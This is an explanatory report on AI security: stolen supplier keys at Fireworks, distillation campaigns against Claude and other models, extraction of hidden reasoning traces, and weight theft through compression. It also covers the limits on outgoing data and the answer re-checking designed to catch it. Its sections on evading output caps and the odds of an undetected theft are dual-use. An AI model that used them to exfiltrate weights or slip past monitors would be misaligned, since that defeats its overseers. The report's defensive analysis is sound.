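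McCarthy and Ramati work at the cloud security company Wiz, which has also studied what thieves do with keys stolen from AI suppliers. In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) followed two business customers' keys stolen in a breach of a supplier they do not name. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, the thieves tested both keys from a home internet address. Four days later, they began using one key heavily and made about 800,000 calls to AI models in 30 hours.

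These two keys had previously been used mostly from the supplier's machines. A rule that accepted them only from those machines would have blocked the calls from the home address. Blocking known bad addresses is much less effective, because attackers can keep switching addresses. McCarthy and Ramati counted more than 220 addresses used against a single target in one campaign.

Credentials that last a few hours, like the certificates in C8s, would have expired before the heavy use began, though they would not have stopped the first test. They would have protected less if the intruder could still request new ones.

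A network rule might also have protected Uber's and Cursor's storage if the intruder connected from outside Fireworks. It would not have stopped an intruder working through Fireworks' own machines, because it would have accepted those machines' addresses. Limiting what the credentials could read would have helped in both cases. For example, if Fireworks needed only part of a licence record, Uber could have left the rest out of the shared storage.

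### Copies outside the inference service

Model weights and data are often stored outside the service that answers users' requests. Developers can create another copy each time they collect a dataset, train, adapt, test or back up a model, or investigate an error. These copies are often in systems with looser access rules because engineers need to change things quickly.

Training programs regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, in case a machine fails. A run of 10,000 steps that saves a checkpoint every 500 steps produces 20 copies, the last of which is the finished model. Encrypting only that copy for the inference service leaves the other 19 unencrypted, and the later ones may be almost as useful to a thief. Protecting the model requires encrypting or deleting these checkpoints too, or running the training inside a TEE.

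Prompts get copied in a similar way. Even if a service deletes a chat as soon as it has answered, another feature may keep a transcript for analysis, and a training team may keep a sample. Notion's live product and its Insights feature both used Fireworks, and the stolen transcripts came from the Insights data.

### One supplier, many companies' users

An Uber driver had no contract with Fireworks and no practical way to inspect its security. In the second incident, the intruder reached Fireworks through its cloud supplier, which added another company to the chain of suppliers. Customers who check only their direct supplier can miss this kind of dependence.

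Fireworks was one of at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October, according to Read and McCarthy. By 23 November, McCarthy and Ramati had counted another 20 related disclosures. The attacks they describe came from many unrelated groups rather than a single campaign.

Similar trust between companies exists outside AI services. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes how an intruder used credentials from the data company Qubole to enter several of its customers' cloud accounts. The customers had set up their accounts to trust Qubole, so the intruder did not have to steal a separate password from each.

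### What Fireworks repaired

Fireworks' fixes mostly address identities and network access. 杨 reports that Fireworks replaced affected credentials and service accounts, removed unnecessary privileges, closed network paths and isolated affected systems. It also restricted access to storage and analytics systems and improved its logging and monitoring. These changes should make it harder for someone with one stolen credential to move between systems.

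Fireworks also temporarily disabled self-service uploads and downloads of datasets for batch inference and training. It moved the training jobs of one product, Fireworks Lab, to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection. This matters because it covers work outside the inference service. 杨 does not say whether Fireworks removed customers' data from its development machines.

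The announced repairs do not include TEEs or customer-controlled encryption keys. Without these, an intruder who again gets credentials for storage might be able to read the files, depending on how Fireworks encrypts them. The repairs also give Notion no technical way to check that Fireworks deletes its data.

The customers also made changes. Notion switched off Insights and stopped using Fireworks to run open-weight models. Cursor moved its inference elsewhere, expanded its searches for exposed credentials and, where possible, restricted the locations from which its suppliers' credentials work. This restriction would make a stolen supplier key less useful even if the supplier took days to report the theft.

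## Copying a model through its outputs

A paying customer can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into anything, by sending it prompts and training another model on the answers. A TEE can't prevent this. It hides prompts and answers from the host, but the customer has to receive the answers in readable form, and the attested program is working as intended when it sends them.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Toner (2026) cited Google's Gemini Flash models, which are cheaper versions distilled from larger Gemini models. Toner also said that academics commonly distil commercial models for research. The dispute is about companies that secretly distil a competitor's model against its terms of use.

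### The September 2026 warning

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The White House had made a similar accusation in an April memo, which Axios described in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

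The companies allegedly obtained training material, not weights. The agencies list reasoning, software engineering, mathematics and agentic functions (carrying out tasks with tools) among the abilities copied. To evade regional restrictions, the companies used a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", as well as cloud providers and resellers that hide the user's identity. They also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and their software switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one.

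More detailed figures come from one of the affected companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) counts the exchanges with Claude that it attributes to each campaign:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |

In February, Anthropic had reported a combined 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 850 per account. These counts do not measure how much the exchanges improved the resulting models.

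The campaigns also exposed customers' data. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling them, returned Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. The forwarded requests included working credentials for a Russian government database. If Moonshot had run published code in a TEE, outsiders could have seen that the program sent prompts to another company.

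#### Replies and doubts

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that US companies also use, including on Chinese models (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to its own technological strength (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

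Moonshot had already rejected a similar accusation in July about Kimi K3, its largest model. 李 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* that an executive attributed K3's gains to original changes in its architecture. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes an employee, Randy Xia, joking that it would be a world record to distill Anthropic's Fable and then train and release K3 in the 15 days between the two launches. The short gap makes it unlikely that Fable supplied most of K3's ability, but it doesn't rule out distillation, because a developer can train most of a model first and add a teacher's answers in the final stage. 李 reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3 on other grounds, also accepted that distillation could not explain its performance. OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese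 lab of distilling models*.

In July, outside researchers complained that the US had shown no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The September publications give much more detail, but outsiders still can't examine the account records behind them. Some of the advisory's dates also conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they name only R1 and V3.

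### Hidden reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are valuable for training a student model because they demonstrate a method as well as the answer. For example, the steps 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408 demonstrate a way to multiply that works for other numbers, while "17 × 24 = 408" alone provides only one fact.

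Developers therefore often hide the raw trace. Anthropic's service gives the customer a reference that it uses to look up the trace when the conversation continues. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and used them in new sessions to get Claude to reveal the reasoning.

A related flaw at OpenAI became public on 26 October. Researchers at Xint found that they could move reasoning traces between models through OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens a long conversation's history so the model can continue it. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that this could make it cheaper to distil a rival model. Xint's finding is not evidence that a competitor used the flaw.

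Both weaknesses came from how the services handled hidden text, so the same software would have had them inside a TEE too. A developer could reduce the risk by tying each saved trace to one account, conversation and model, much as a random challenge ties an attestation report to one check.

### The agencies' advice

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that US companies do three things:

- **Detect suspicious use.** Warning signs include heavy use of a cheap subscription, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and individual accounts with the traffic of a large business.
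- **Subtly alter answers to suspected distillers.** This would make the answers less useful as training data.
- **Share information.** The campaigns spread their requests across model developers, cloud platforms and resellers, so each company sees only part of the activity.

The advice to alter answers is the most questionable. The Next Web objects that honest customers suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it. Many customers could be affected. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would flag 900 distillers' accounts and about 5,000 honest customers' accounts.

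Secretly altering answers also conflicts with verifiable services such as PCC. If the published program contains the code that degrades answers, distillers can study it, and if that code runs elsewhere, users can't verify how the service treats them.

### Stealing the weights themselves

Distillation copies what a model does without revealing its weights. Suppose a model has two layers, which multiply the input by 2 and then by 3. A customer who sends 1, 4 and 10 gets back 6, 24 and 60. A student model with the weights 1 and 6 gives the same answers, but the customer who trained it still doesn't know that the original weights are 2 and 3.

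Students of large models are much less exact copies. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) write in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that students typically perform significantly worse than their teachers. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation could bring large gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. These findings are compatible, since a student can improve a lot and still trail its teacher. Anthropic also warns that a student may gain dangerous abilities that barely appear in the exchanges, without acquiring the teacher's safeguards.

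| | Distillation | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A customer account | The weights, plus the key if they are encrypted |
| Result | A different model with some of the same abilities | The same model |
| Does a TEE help? | No | Yes, unless the attacker takes over the program inside it |

(Brown and colleagues mention earlier attacks that blur this distinction by calculating a simple classifier's weights, or a language model's last layer, from outputs alone.)

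#### Limits on outgoing data

An attacker who exploits a bug in the approved inference program could read the weights inside a TEE, but would still have to send them out of the data centre. Weights are large, so a limit on outgoing data can make this very slow:

days needed = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 ÷ bytes allowed per day

Brown and colleagues credit Greenblatt with the 2024 proposal to cap uploads from model servers at the minimum that customers need. A model with one trillion 8-bit parameters takes up 1,000 GB. With a cap of 1 GB a day, copying it would take 1,000 days, and the model might be worth little by then.

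A cap only counts bytes, so it works on encrypted traffic and doesn't require anyone to read prompts. It has to cover the whole system. If 10,000 servers could each send 1 GB a day, together they could send the model in under two and a half hours. The equipment that enforces the cap also has to be outside the attacker's control, which is why the draft SL5 standard relies on hardware.

The main difficulty with capping output is that popular services send a lot of data. If an answer takes up 4 KB, a 1 GB cap allows 250,000 answers. Alibaba's campaign alone received nearly 3 million answers in a day. A 1 GB cap would therefore suit an internal research system better than a large public service.

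#### Compressing the weights first

An attacker can also compress the weights before sending them. Developers already compress models, but they need the result to run quickly. Brown and colleagues pointed out that a thief can accept a slow reconstruction and some retraining afterwards, which allows much stronger compression.

Their method divides the weights into small groups, replaces each group with the closest entry in a shared list, and stores a few corrections. They tested it on Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, and compressed it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. They then retrained the model on one billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data, and its accuracy on a standard multiple-choice exam ended up 1.6% lower than before compression. A model that started with random weights and received the same retraining did no better than guessing, so most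 of the ability survived in the compressed weights.

Brown and colleagues also give a formula for the thief's chance of finishing undetected. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*) raised to the number of days. The table applies their results to the trillion-parameter example, with a cap of 1 GB a day and a 1% daily chance of detection:

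| Bits per parameter | Size | Days needed | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 144 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 12.5 | 88% |

The last row is speculative. Brown and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-70B might shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter, 160 times smaller than its 16-bit version, because its compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals. They tested smaller models from the Pythia family at various levels of compression and found that performance declined smoothly, with a bend in the curve at around 0.1 bits per parameter. They report no such test for Llama-3-70B. Their results for Qwen2-7B were less impressive than for the smaller model. At 1.52 bits per parameter and with much less retraining, it scored 48.5% on the exam, compared with 34.0% for a standard compression method and the roughly 70% its developers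 had reported for the original. This evidence is too limited to assume that a frontier model could lose seven-eighths of its size without harm, but a defender shouldn't count on having 1,000 days either.

Brown and colleagues tested defences that make weights harder to compress or for an attacker to locate. They preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that helps the owner prove where a stolen copy came from. The watermark requires few resources, but it only helps after the theft.

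### Re-running answers to check them

A busy service can't set its output cap very low, so an attacker might try to send the weights out hidden in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes re-running a sample of answers on a separate, trusted machine to check whether the model would have produced them.

This is possible because the randomness in a model's answers is repeatable. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the serving program uses a pseudorandom number to choose one. Anyone who has the seed, the starting value for these numbers, can generate them again. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 60% and "negative" 40%, and the program chooses "positive" whenever the random number is below 0.60. If the number is 0.35, an honest server returns "positive", so a checker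 can tell that something is wrong if the answer is "negative".

Exact matching would cause false alarms, because different hardware rounds numbers slightly differently. The same random number, 0.5999, might select "positive" on one machine and "negative" on another. The checker therefore measures how plausible each token is and allows for differences that rounding could explain. It can process the finished text in parallel, which is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as generating it one token at a time.

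It also doesn't have to check every answer. If it re-runs a random 1% of answers and an attacker has altered 500, there is a 99.3% chance that it will check at least one altered answer.

Rinberg and colleagues tested models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they estimate that with checking, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the service's traffic without being detected, which would slow a theft more than 200-fold. Stealing a 1 TB model would then take over 200 days instead of about one.

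Compression weakens this protection too. If a service sends 1,000 GB a day and the attacker can use 0.5% of that to carry stolen data, they can steal 5 GB a day. Stealing the full model would take 200 days, but the compressed 144 GB version would take 29.

The false-alarm rate also matters for a large service. The paper reports it as below 1% in the abstract but as 0.01% in the introduction. For a million checked answers, that means up to 10,000 false alarms versus 100. Some alarms would still be useful, because the same check can reveal software bugs.

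Output checking cannot detect distillation, because the answers a distiller collects are what the model should have produced. It also doesn't help if the weights leave by another route, such as a stolen backup. Rinberg and colleagues present output checking as a step from SL3 towards SL4 on RAND's scale, with stronger protection still to come. Anthropic, where one of them works, now runs a check with a similar purpose on its production traffic.

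### What an operator can see in a confidential service

Output checking requires access to both the prompt and the answer, and that access also makes distillation easier to detect. Alibaba's operators, for example, added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. A service operator who can read prompts can search for that instruction, but a confidential service hides prompts and answers from its operator.

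| Signal | Ordinary service | Confidential service with named accounts | Anonymous service such as PCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up details | Visible | Visible | Visible when the service issues credentials |
| Number of requests per account | Visible | Visible | Only the number of tokens issued |
| Wording of prompts | Visible | Hidden | Hidden |
| Similar prompts from many accounts | Visible | Hidden | Hidden |

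A provider can still detect the warning signs that the agencies list, such as new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, without reading prompts. An anonymous service can also limit how many tokens it issues. If each account had been limited to 100 requests a day, Alibaba's 3 million would have required 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500. That limit would have made the campaign more expensive, but not impossible.

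Other kinds of misuse are harder to recognise from volume, because a single conversation may be enough to cause harm. Anthropic argues that safe access to its models for sensitive biology requires some data retention. It found that researchers linked to states of concern evaded its controls partly by abusing arrangements under which the company keeps no data.

#### Checks inside the TEE

One compromise is to let an attested program read the prompts and report only a limited result. WhatsApp and Google already use separate confidential machines to check answers against their content policies. A similar program could detect and refuse requests to extract the model's reasoning, without any employee seeing the text.

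A stateless checker would have trouble detecting distillation through ordinary-looking requests. A distiller's coding question may be identical to a programmer's, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many accounts over time. A stateless checker deletes the data needed for that comparison. Suppose the checker instead keeps only a daily count of suspicious requests for each account. An account with 850 would stand out, but a distiller who spread 3 million requests over 300,000 accounts would make only ten from each.

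Someone also has to write the checker's rules. Anthropic describes a lab that tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find out which would reveal Claude's reasoning. Staff who cannot read any prompts would find it hard to recognise a new technique or correct a false alarm. Publishing the rules would let users verify them, but attackers could read them too. If the rules stay secret, users can't tell whether the checker is looking for distillation or for something else, such as political opinions.

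Output checking could also run in a TEE. The inference server would send encrypted samples to an attested checker, which would re-run them, report any mismatch and delete the text. The checker would need both the weights and the prompts, so attackers would have another place to steal them from. It should also use a different kind of processor from the inference server, or one hardware flaw could compromise both machines. After a reported mismatch, investigators would have to decide whether to open a user's conversation or act on evidence they couldn't read.

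A company can instead check its customers before giving them access. For its most sensitive biological capabilities, Anthropic favours using information about a customer's account and institution, along with filters and data retention. Customers would give up some anonymity but might not have to reveal as many prompts. However, the proxy services in Anthropic's report already used API keys stolen from legitimate companies. An operator who can't read prompts would have little more than a change in volume or location to distinguish the thief from the verified customer.
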